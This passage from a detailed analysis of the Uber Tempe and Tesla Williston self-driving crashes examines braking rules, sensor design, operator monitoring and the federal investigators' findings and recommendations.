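| 7 m/s², with jerk allowed up to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 0.92 g, after an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds | 14 mph |
| 0.92 g, with no delay at all | Stops just short |

The second row suggests that action suppression, the best known of these rules, had a limited effect by itself. If Uber had removed only the suppression, the software would have calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision, and would have sounded its alert a second earlier while slowing gradually. If Uber had also allowed braking to mitigate the collision, the jerk limit would still have kept the car from reaching maximum permitted braking before it hit Herzberg. Uber would have had to change all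 three rules to reduce the impact speed substantially. An impact at 23 mph has about a third of the energy of one at 39 mph, a difference that could well have decided whether she survived.

The software followed Uber's specification for braking, so the braking was not a performance failure in the sense that the classifier's errors were. The specification lacked a correct response to a real hazard that the software recognized late while the operator was looking elsewhere. The response Uber had written for that case assumed that a person would already be dealing with the hazard.

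### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

Volvo built the SUV with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, a system called City Safety that could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. These functions worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control.

According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber both gave two technical reasons for switching off City Safety. The radars of the two companies' systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to decide which command should take priority if both systems tried to brake at once. Neither reason concerned City Safety's ability to detect pedestrians. Switching it off broke no federal safety standard, because none required cars to have such a system.

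In August 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a safety group backed by insurers, criticized Uber for this decision. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe (Claims Journal, 2018).

Volvo's simulation supports him. Volvo created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video, and assumed the driver did nothing. In 17 of them the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In the 17 successful runs the car didn't have to stop before reaching her path, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear of it.

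The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is a generous assumption for a person in dark clothing at night, and the manufacturer had an obvious interest in a good result. The SUV was also going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and Volvo designed City Safety's pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph.

Track tests are better evidence because they use real sensors. Thatcham Research drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, but doesn't say how often each happened. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. At speeds up to 37 mph, that car avoided an adult pedestrian crossing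 its path.

The tests make it likely that Volvo's City Safety would at least have greatly reduced the impact speed. They don't show that it was a better perception system than Uber's overall, since it had a much narrower task and didn't have to drive the car through a city. But Uber had replaced a working safeguard with software that, in an emergency, braked less hard and in fewer situations. The NTSB similarly concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

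### One operator as the backstop

Uber's rules for emergencies relied mainly on the operator. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and to take over when a collision was about to happen. According to the NTSB, Uber expected operators to intervene only if the danger was real, not if the software had made an error or misclassified something. The operator therefore had to separate real hazards from false ones, which Uber didn't trust its software to do. The system didn't alert the operator when it detected a possible hazard.

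The suppression period lasted only about a second, which gave the operator very little time to do this. The operator in Tempe looked back at the road about a second before impact, before any alert had sounded, and needed about that long to act. A silent pause that short is almost no use unless the operator has already noticed the danger.

An attentive operator would have had more time, which NTSB estimated at two to four seconds, to notice Herzberg and start responding. The lower figure is based on the SUV coming out of a curve until 3.9 seconds before impact, since drivers in a curve don't usually look far outside their own lane. To stop before reaching her, the operator needed to be braking fully by about 2 seconds before impact.

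But the operator was often not watching the road. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the previous loop of the route. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her phone's records show it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet used for reporting events, but its data show no interaction at the time.

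Uber's test cars used to carry two operators. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other, in the passenger seat, followed the system on a laptop and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It said that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. The tablet did make recording easier, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who might notice a hazard or object to her watching television.

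Uber had some evidence that operators didn't always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. It found them through video checks, which it described as infrequent and which usually followed a report of a possible violation, so the true number may have been higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of this operator before the crash.

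The NTSB drew on research showing that people monitor automation poorly, and that they get worse at detecting its failures as those failures become rarer. Uber dealt with false alarms by relying on the operator, but the low base rate that causes false alarms also makes her attention drift, because for hours at a time nothing happens.

The operator deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a television show, which is more than a lapse of attention in a dull job, and many other operators presumably did the work properly. But a safeguard that depends on one person's continuous attention needs a way to check that they are paying attention, and Uber's cameras recorded the operator without alerting anyone.

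### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, after first shortening the suppression period to less than a second and checking the effect. The software could also brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Uber had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The higher jerk limit alone cuts the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35, and shortens the calculated stopping distance at 44.7 mph by about 10 meters, to 32 meters.

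Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for when each system's braking command should take priority. Both obstacles had been real, but the companies removed them within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

Uber told NTSB that neither false alarms nor hard braking for nonexistent hazards had increased. This only somewhat weakens the original case for suppression, because the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the new limits allow a stop in about 11 meters, and the software has more time to correct an error before it must brake hard. Uber had also changed other parts of the software, which may have reduced false alarms independently. Its report doesn't show how the same rules would have performed at 45 mph.

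Uber also put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The chime might have come too late in Tempe, where the operator's last look down lasted about five seconds. The reports may be more useful, since they can reveal a habit of looking down before it contributes to a crash.

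## Why did Tesla's Autopilot not register the trailer near Williston?

The data from Joshua Brown's Tesla contain no sign that the car ever detected the truck. Uber's software, by contrast, tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds but misread what she was doing.

### What the car recorded

The Model S had no standard crash recorder, and no rule required one. It stored readings on a memory card, but the NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret them. Tesla supplied data on 53 variables and text about 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash.

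Brown made his last input 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, raising the cruising speed to 74 mph. Tesla's adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets unless it detects a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, which it then follows. It detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the 41-minute trip, but not in the last 1 minute 35 seconds. The forward collision warning and AEB were both on, but neither activated. NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

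The missing warning matters because a Tesla could warn without braking. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* describes tests by Tesla owners in which the collision warning sounded but the car didn't brake. Tesla explained that automatic emergency braking doesn't activate while the driver can still steer clear. If the car near Williston had detected the trailer and only the braking had been withheld, it would probably have warned Brown. The fault therefore seems to lie earlier, in detection or classification. Uber's software, by contrast, did recognize an emergency, but a rule prevented it from braking.

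Nobody knows what the camera's software computed. The images investigators recovered from the memory card came from an unrelated earlier event. There is no record of the truck, but a sensor could still have detected the trailer and the software could have discarded the signal. Every explanation of the miss is therefore an inference from the system's design.

### A camera for rear ends and a radar for traffic ahead

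The most detailed explanation is in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the federal defect investigation. The car monitored the road ahead mainly using one camera and one radar. According to Electronic Design, the camera was a one-megapixel monochrome unit near the rear-view mirror, and it sent images to a processor made by Mobileye, a Tesla supplier.

That processor, the EyeQ3, identified targets using what NHTSA calls "a large dataset of the rear images of vehicles". The side of a tractor-trailer would not have been a "true" target in that dataset. From the side, a refrigerated trailer is a long pale panel with a gap underneath, and it doesn't look much like the rear of a vehicle. NHTSA adds that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. It doesn't give the size of the dataset or say whether it contained any side views. The result would have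 been much the same whether side views were missing or were present but not marked as something to brake for.

Tesla's radar had a different limitation. According to NHTSA, it was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. If the Tesla is doing 74 mph, a car ahead doing 60 mph gets closer at 14 mph, which marks it as traffic. Bridges, road signs and parked cars get closer at 74 mph. A trailer moving straight across the road also gets closer at about 74 mph, because it has almost no speed in the Tesla's direction of travel. By speed alone, the radar can hardly distinguish the trailer from the bridges and signs that the car routinely passes safely.

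Each choice made sense for a system meant to keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead. A driver following another car sees its rear, and the two cars move in the same direction. The dataset matched the job the designers had in mind, which didn't include detecting trucks crossing the highway.

### What happens when both sensors must agree

Tesla's automatic emergency braking activated only if the camera and the radar both detected the same target. The probability of braking was therefore the probability that the camera detected the object, multiplied by the probability that the radar also detected it given that the camera had. This product cannot exceed the detection rate of the weaker sensor.

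The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that the two sensors make their errors independently:

| Object | Camera reports a target | Radar reports a target | Car brakes if both must agree | Car brakes if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of a car ahead | 98% | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |
| Crossing trailer that only the camera misses | 2% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Crossing trailer that both sensors usually miss | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 12% |
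| Harmless object | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |

For the rear of a car, the agreement rule lowers detection only slightly, from 98 to 96 percent, and cuts false alarms from one harmless object in a thousand to one in a million. That works very well for a driver who never meets a crossing truck. But if the camera misses the trailer, the radar's 98 percent detection rate doesn't help, because both sensors must agree. Uber had reduced false alarms by adding a second of delay. Tesla's rule also reduced them, but it made the system miss things that only one sensor could recognize.

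The third row is closer to NHTSA's description of the Williston crash, since there were reasons why both sensors would disregard the trailer. Engineers combine a camera and a radar partly because they fail in different conditions. Fog, for example, hampers a camera much more than a radar. That benefit disappears if the designers build both subsystems around the same scenario. NHTSA says that both were designed for front-to-rear collisions, so neither was designed for a vehicle crossing the road. In that case, relaxing the agreement rule would have helped only if the radar's processing had also changed.

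### Objects that the camera could not name

A footnote in NHTSA's report complicates this account. It says that while cruise control was on, as it was in Brown's car, the system was "also designed to detect and avoid impacts with pedestrians and stationary objects" in the car's path. NTSB describes what appears to be the same function. With cruise control on, the car could brake for an object that the camera detected but couldn't classify as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it.

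The car had two ways to trigger emergency braking. The first required the EyeQ3 to recognize a vehicle, which it could do only if it detected something resembling a rear end. The second responded to unclassified obstacles and didn't require a vehicle's rear to be visible. A classifier that had never learned the sides of trailers explains why the first failed, but not why the second did.

The trailer was moving across the road but had almost no speed along it, and by the time of the crash it blocked Brown's whole lane. A requirement to brake for stationary objects in the car's path could reasonably cover this case, and a driver told about such a function would surely expect the car to brake for the trailer. But NHTSA places braking for crossing vehicles outside the system's expected capabilities and doesn't explain how the obstacle function fits with that.

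The trailer's height is one possible reason Autopilot missed it. Tesla told Electrek that since January 2016 its cars had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" (the road surface as the camera sees it) in their path if the radar signature was consistent with it. Scrapes on the Tesla's hood, about 3 feet above the ground, match a marker lamp on the lower side of the trailer. The road continued under the trailer between the truck's wheels, so much of the road surface may have looked unbroken to the software. No one can check this without images from the crash.

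Autopilot's failure to register the trailer was a specification gap if Tesla required its cars to brake only for vehicles ahead and stationary objects, and a performance failure if Tesla required them to brake for anything that blocked the road. Tesla's public statement suggests a performance failure, while NHTSA's analysis suggests a gap. NHTSA's analysis is better supported because it draws on tests and an industry survey as well as Tesla's description.

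### How crossing traffic dropped out of the tests

The industry had considered crossing collisions years before the crash. In 2007 NHTSA sponsored a project to develop tests for cars that brake on their own when a crash is imminent. *Objective Tests for Automatic Crash Imminent Braking (CIB) Systems* (Carpenter, Feldmann and colleagues, 2011) reported the results for a consortium of the suppliers Continental and Delphi and the carmakers Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz.

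The consortium used crash databases to choose priority scenarios, partly by how severe the injuries were. It asked sensor suppliers what their technology could do in each scenario, built prototype cars and developed track tests. It then ran the tests with a range of system settings to check whether the results differed between better and worse systems.

Three tests passed, all for rear-end collisions in which the vehicle ahead was stopped, moving more slowly or braking. The consortium judged that its pedestrian tests needed further development. It labeled the tests for straight crossing paths, left turns across the path, oncoming vehicles, and poles and trees "not validated" and beyond the project's scope.

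NHTSA quotes the consortium's reasons. No system responded reliably in these tests, whatever its configuration or settings. The events leading up to such crashes were hard to predict, and making the systems more sensitive to them could cause more false braking. In the straight-crossing test, the car usually recognized the target "very late or not at all prior to impact". The consortium thought emergency braking was unlikely to cover these crashes soon and that other safety technologies might address them better.

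The consortium listed crossing collisions because of the crash data, then dropped them because the sensors of the day couldn't handle them. That was sensible for a research project that had to deliver usable tests, but the decision had consequences beyond the project. NHTSA's rating program used the same three rear-end situations. In March 2016, two months before the Williston crash, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety described a commitment by 20 manufacturers to make AEB standard on nearly all new cars by 2022. The two organizations predicted a 40 percent reduction in rear-end crashes and gave no figure for any other kind.

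After the crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none reported that any automatic emergency braking system through model year 2016 was designed for crossing traffic. Some carmakers had told their customers about this kind of limitation. BMW's manual, for example, warned that its adaptive cruise control would not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and warned broadly that the list was incomplete.

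NHTSA also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track in the three rear-end situations, driving them first manually, then with adaptive cruise control, then with automatic steering as well. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these tests, and the cruise control alone usually braked enough. NHTSA then tested them with a realistic artificial car that crossed their path or turned left in front of them, and neither responded effectively.

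The Mercedes result makes it unlikely that the miss at Williston was peculiar to Tesla, but it doesn't prove that the 2011 project caused the miss. Tesla wasn't a member of the consortium, and nothing in NHTSA's report shows that Tesla or Mobileye took their requirements from it. Perhaps every company ran into the same technical limits, but the project's tests gave them no reason to go further. In 2016, the cars on sale largely couldn't handle the situations that the tests had left out as "beyond scope".

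### White paint, a bright sky and an overhead sign

Tesla first attributed the crash to the trailer's appearance. In a blog post of June 30, 2016, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, it wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". In a longer extract, in Charged EVs' *Tesla driver killed in crash with Autopilot engaged*, Tesla added that the car passed underneath because of the trailer's high ride height, its position across the road and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact".

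Mobileye gave a different explanation. Its chief communications officer, Dan Galves, said in a statement published by Electrek that automatic emergency braking "is defined as rear-end collision avoidance" and that systems at the time were not designed to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018, and Galves expected the European safety ratings to include it from 2020.

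Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot itself, from many components, and that the car could brake for any obstruction that both sensors confirmed. It said the car did not brake for the trailer because of the trailer's high white side and a radar signature "that would have looked very similar to an overhead sign."

These accounts differ on what would have happened if the trailer had been dark green and the sky gray. If Tesla's is right, the camera would have had a much better chance of detecting the trailer, and the car might have braked. The color would have made little difference under Mobileye's and NHTSA's accounts, because the system wasn't built to brake for crossing vehicles.

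The track tests support Mobileye and NHTSA. The cars in those tests also failed with crossing targets, and NHTSA mentions neither white paint nor a bright sky as a reason. The weather evidence is less decisive. NTSB placed the sun high in the sky and behind the Tesla, and a witness said that glare wasn't a problem. But even without glare, low contrast can make a sunlit white panel hard to pick out against a pale sky when the sun is behind the viewer.

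The companies also had opposite interests. Mobileye wanted to show that its chip had done its job, and Tesla wanted to show that its system had met an unusual situation. But both may be partly right, because they were describing different functions. Mobileye's statement fits the function that recognizes vehicles, and Tesla's fits the obstacle detection that Tesla says it added in January 2016. Low contrast could have made obstacle detection miss the trailer, while vehicle recognition would have missed it regardless of contrast.

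Tesla's remark about the overhead sign is the more useful half of its explanation because it fits NHTSA's account of the radar and points to a known problem. During the 2011 project, the consortium collected six weeks of data on ordinary roads to study the causes of false braking, which included overhead objects. Designers therefore program cars to ignore radar returns from these objects, and a car may then also ignore a high trailer across the road. However, Tesla wrote that the trailer's signature "would have" looked like a sign, which reads more like an inference from the design than a report of recorded data.

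Tesla's blog post also implied that the bright sky had hidden the trailer from Brown, the driver. This claim is weaker than the one about Autopilot, because the NTSB concluded that Brown wasn't attentive to the driving task, though it couldn't determine why.

### Seven seconds in view, perhaps two in the lane

NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, or about 33 meters per second, the car covers roughly 230 meters in that time. Under steady braking at an assumed 7 m/s², it needs about 78 meters to stop:

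*v*² / (2*a*) = 33.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 78 m

A driver who took two seconds to react would have traveled another 66 meters and still stopped almost 90 meters short of the truck. The NTSB's sight distance of 1,132 feet (345 meters) leaves even more room. Electronic Design gives the radar's specified range in ideal conditions as 525 feet (about 160 meters), twice the stopping distance.

An attentive person therefore had plenty of time. An automatic system had much less if it reacted only to objects already in its lane, because the truck was in view for far longer than it was in the way. The Tesla was in the right-hand lane, so the truck first had to cross the median and the left lane. The car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front bumper. Investigators had no recorded speed for the truck, but dividing those 45 feet by a plausible speed gives a rough idea of how long it had been in front of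 the car:

| Assumed speed of the truck | Time since its front crossed the car's line | Distance left for the car | Result of braking at 7 m/s² from that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.1 s | 102 m | Stops about 24 m short |
| 15 mph | 2.1 s | 68 m | Reaches the truck's path at about 26 mph |
| 20 mph | 1.5 s | 51 m | Reaches the truck's path at about 43 mph |

These figures are calculated from NTSB's measurements, assuming the truck moved straight across at a constant speed. They leave out the time the software would have needed to reach a decision, though slowing the car would have given the truck longer to clear the lane.

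If the truck was crossing at 15 mph, a system that waited for it to block the lane would have braked slightly too late to stop. One that reacted as the truck entered the left lane would have had about 95 meters, enough to stop. To react that early, the system would have had to treat a vehicle in the next lane as a threat by predicting from its sideways movement that it would cross the car's path. Uber's software needed to make the same kind of prediction in Tempe. Adding pictures of trailer sides to the EyeQ3's dataset would have helped the car recognize the truck, but the car would also have needed a rule for predicting what a truck seen from the side is about to do.

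The consortium's 2011 complaint that crossing targets appear too briefly is only half right for Williston. The road was straight, the view was clear and the truck was large, but a system designed for traffic ahead would have treated the truck as relevant for only a short time.

### Version 8

Within months, Tesla began to change both the driver warnings and the use of radar. On September 11, 2016, it announced that radar would become Autopilot's primary sensor (Fortune, 2016). It sent the new software, version 8, to its whole fleet on September 23.

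The old software monitored a driver's attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before showing its first reminder. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was active on Brown's last trip, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime, and he always responded before the second, louder chime.

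Version 8 shortened the wait before a warning above 45 mph to three minutes behind another vehicle and two minutes on an open road. According to the NTSB, it also added a lockout that switches off the automatic steering after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarts the car.

The shorter wait might not have helped Brown. He had adjusted the cruise control 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, which according to NHTSA the car counted as a sign of engagement. If the adjustment restarted the timer, a two-minute limit would have expired about nine seconds after the crash. The penalty could have mattered more, since he had already received more than three warnings. But NHTSA describes it as applying to drivers who fail to respond adequately, and Brown did respond to his chimes. Whether he would have lost the use of Autopilot depends on how Tesla counted warnings, and knowing about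 the penalty might also have changed how he drove.

The change to the radar addressed the missed trailer more directly. Tesla wrote in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) that it had fitted the radar in October 2014 only as a supplement to the camera. It now believed that the car could brake on radar alone, without confirmation from the camera. In such cases, the two sensors no longer had to agree, so the camera could no longer prevent braking by failing to detect an object.

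Without the camera's confirmation, Tesla needed another way to avoid false alarms. Tesla explained that metal reflects radar so strongly that a discarded soda can with its concave end facing the car may look like a large obstacle. The new software took in six times as many radar objects as before, with more information about each. It compared snapshots taken every tenth of a second to judge whether an object was real and whether the car was likely to hit it.

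Overhead signs and bridges were harder because a sign above a rise in the road, or a bridge over a dip, often looks like something the car will hit. By the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake. Tesla planned to map these false alarms. At first, its cars would only record where the radar detected stationary objects, and compare the moments when they would have braked with what their drivers did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist" of places where the radar return was harmless. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently on radar alone. They would brake at full strength only when the system calculated about a 99.99 percent chance of a collision.

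This is a clever way to collect requirements that nobody could write by hand. Thousands of drivers show the system where an overhead sign is by driving under it, so no engineer has to define one. The method also suits the Williston problem better than more training images would, because a truck crossing a highway isn't on any map of fixed objects, so its radar return should stand out as new.

The whitelist is still an implicit specification, and it has its own gaps. If a truck stops under a whitelisted bridge, the software must distinguish the truck's radar return from the bridge's, and Tesla's post doesn't explain how. The whitelist also doesn't help when the software rejects a radar return for another reason, such as a crossing vehicle's lack of speed along the road.

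The update also let the cruise control brake harder sooner and improved its response to vehicles cutting in, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, which reprinted the post and its release notes. Neither mentions crossing traffic. Tesla's boldest example was a UFO landing on the freeway in zero visibility, for which it said the car "should almost always hit the brakes correctly". Tesla published no test with a trailer. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, another Tesla drove under the side of a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, and lost its roof, as Brown's car had.

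## Which gaps did the investigators name, and which are later interpretation?

In their official reports, federal investigators described most of the missing requirements in both systems only as facts about how the software worked. They included just one, the use of Autopilot on roads outside its intended conditions, in a statement of cause.

### Causes, contributing factors and findings

An NTSB report first describes what happened and how the equipment worked, then analyzes those facts. The board members adopt a numbered list of findings and a short statement of probable cause, which can also name contributing factors. These conclusions do not determine legal liability, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages.

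The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It named three contributing factors within Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named two factors outside the company: Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing.

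That statement doesn't mention perception or path prediction. They appear in one of the 19 findings, where NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its system's functional limitations and gave the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path as an example. NTSB expected a system under development to have some limitations, so it criticized how Uber managed them rather than their existence.

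NTSB gave the probable cause of the Williston crash as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The Florida Highway Patrol also cited the truck driver for failing to yield. NTSB named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's guidance warned against.

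In one of its 13 Williston findings, NTSB came close to describing a specification gap when it wrote that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". But it never wrote that Tesla should have designed the system to do so, and it placed its analysis of the collision warning and emergency braking under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash".

| Gap | Crash | Kind of gap | Who stated it, and where | Official standing |
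|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's dataset showed the rear ends of vehicles | Williston | Data | NHTSA, in its account of the braking system | Described fact |
| Designs and validated tests left out crossing traffic | Williston | Scenario | NHTSA and NTSB, both citing the 2011 industry project | NTSB finding that the design didn't cover the truck; the omission from the tests is a described fact |
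| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal of crossing | Tempe | Scenario | NTSB, in its description and analysis of the software | Described fact, and one of three reasons given for the wrong prediction; a finding covers it in general terms |
| A change of class discarded the tracking history | Tempe | Taxonomy | NTSB, in the same places | Same as for the missing goal |
| The system treated "other" objects as static | Tempe | Taxonomy | NTSB, in its description of path prediction | Described fact |
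| Autopilot worked on roads outside its design conditions | Williston | Operating limits | NTSB, in its analysis; NHTSA also noted that no road type was off limits | Contributing factor and finding |

The column for the kind of gap is interpretation, since neither agency sorted its observations this way. Some entries could fit under a different kind. For example, the missing goal could count as a taxonomy gap, because a taxonomy includes the behavior the system expects of each class.

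A gap's official standing is also a poor guide to how much it mattered in the crash. The rule for "other" objects has among the weakest standing of the six gaps, and it is not one of the three reasons for the wrong prediction in NTSB's analysis. Yet fixing the other rules would not have made up for this gap.

Later writers on the Tempe crash tend to take one fact that the investigators described and treat it as the explanation, as Ryan et al. did with the discarded tracking history.

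The whole table also depends on what the companies told investigators. The Williston investigation found that nobody can analyze or verify such vehicle data without the manufacturer's involvement. NHTSA obtained Tesla's crash records by subpoena, but a company can only hand over records it has kept.

### Which roads was Autopilot for?

Tesla had addressed in writing the only gap that NTSB called a contributing factor. The owner's manual stated that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". A limited-access road has entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic. US-27A has intersections and driveways, so NTSB concluded that Brown was using Autopilot on a road Tesla hadn't intended it for.

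Tesla's limits were less clear than that suggests. A numbered US highway is a highway in the ordinary sense, although another passage of the manual specified highways with ramps. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A had a grass median about 60 feet wide at the crash site. Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB's chairman, gave a stricter version in his US Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), which listed the absence of cross traffic among Tesla's conditions.

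The car's map data classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway", where Brown could have set a speed of up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip he had driven on State Road 24, which has no center divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" but still let him use Autopilot at up to 5 mph over the speed limit.

Of these versions, only the one in the map data could restrict what the car did, and it allowed roads with crossing traffic. If Tesla had programmed the car to offer Autopilot only on limited-access roads, Brown would have had to steer the car himself near Williston and would probably have watched the road, though the emergency braking would still not have responded to the truck.

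Uber's software enforced its geographic limits by letting operators switch it on only along mapped routes, and the Tempe crash happened on one of them. Enforcing an operational design domain protects people only if the limits keep the car away from situations it can't handle, and Uber could hardly have kept a city test route free of people crossing the street.

### Performing as designed

NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla in January 2017. It had found no defect in the design or performance of the emergency braking or Autopilot systems, and no incidents in which the systems "did not perform as designed". It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

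The quoted words describe a system that passes verification. As NHTSA understood the design, it didn't require the car to brake for a crossing truck, so the car complied with the design throughout the crash.

Validation is a separate question. Tesla let customers use Autopilot on roads with crossing trucks and keep their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. If the system had to be safe under those conditions, it failed validation.

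The form at the front of NHTSA's report lists zero crashes, injuries and deaths, although Brown's death had prompted the investigation. NHTSA doesn't explain the zeros, but the form defines the problem as systems that "may not function as designed", and by that definition his death wouldn't count.

One can reasonably object to calling this a failed validation. As a Level 2 system, Autopilot relied by design on an attentive driver, who would have had ample time to see the truck. On this view, the Williston crash happened because the driver was not paying attention.

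NHTSA mostly shared this view, but it wrote that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind" and cited a 1975 court decision under which a risk from foreseeable misuse can be a safety defect. It ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and concluded that Tesla's countermeasures appeared to deal with the unreasonable risk.

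NHTSA asked a validation question about the driver and answered it in Tesla's favor. Eight months later, NTSB reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that steering wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, and that Tesla's monitoring did not effectively keep drivers engaged. The agencies were partly judging different software. NHTSA credited Tesla for the stricter warnings in version 8, while NTSB's finding concerned the system in Brown's car. NTSB has the better case for that car, since Autopilot kept working although Brown hardly ever had his hands on the wheel.

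NHTSA also calculated from Tesla's mileage data that the rate of airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is the closest thing in the report to a validation of the whole system, but it is weak evidence. The rate after installation covers all miles driven, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. Even if the average rate did fall, crossing traffic could have remained just as dangerous.

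### The recommendations and the replies

NTSB can't compel anyone to act, so its influence depends on its recommendations. These are the ones from the two crashes that concern the use, testing and supervision of automated driving:

| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they designed them for |
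| H-17-41 | Manufacturers of Level 2 systems | Build in safeguards that impose those limits |
| H-17-42 | Manufacturers of Level 2 systems | Sense the driver's engagement better, and alert the driver when it is lacking |
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment report from anyone testing a developmental system on public roads |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including the safeguards for testing |
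| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | The association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the Tempe crash and urge them to adopt both of Arizona's measures |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |

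According to Sumwalt, five manufacturers had responded to H-17-41 by November 2019, describing the steps they were taking. Tesla replied that operational limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's manual, which told drivers where not to use Autosteer. Manufacturers responded better to H-17-42, and in late 2019 NTSB classed their overall response as acceptable while keeping the recommendation open.

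NHTSA declined H-17-38. It said it had no plans to develop such a method and would act if it found a defect trend or "any incidents in which a system did not perform as designed". This wording is almost the same as in its Tesla report and has the same weakness. Searching for defect trends might catch a system with a specification gap, but only after several crashes. NTSB classed the reply as unacceptable, and Sumwalt called NHTSA's reactive approach "misguided".

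NTSB (2019) sent its letters about Tempe in December and asked for answers within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in March and declined both H-19-47 and H-19-48. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the safety of the information in such reports, and it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest approach for now. It still asked NTSB to class the reply as acceptable. The lack of agreed measures did make the reports hard to evaluate, but it was a weaker reason for not collecting them.

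Uber submitted a voluntary self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. It told investigators that a full safety management system would take four or five years. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

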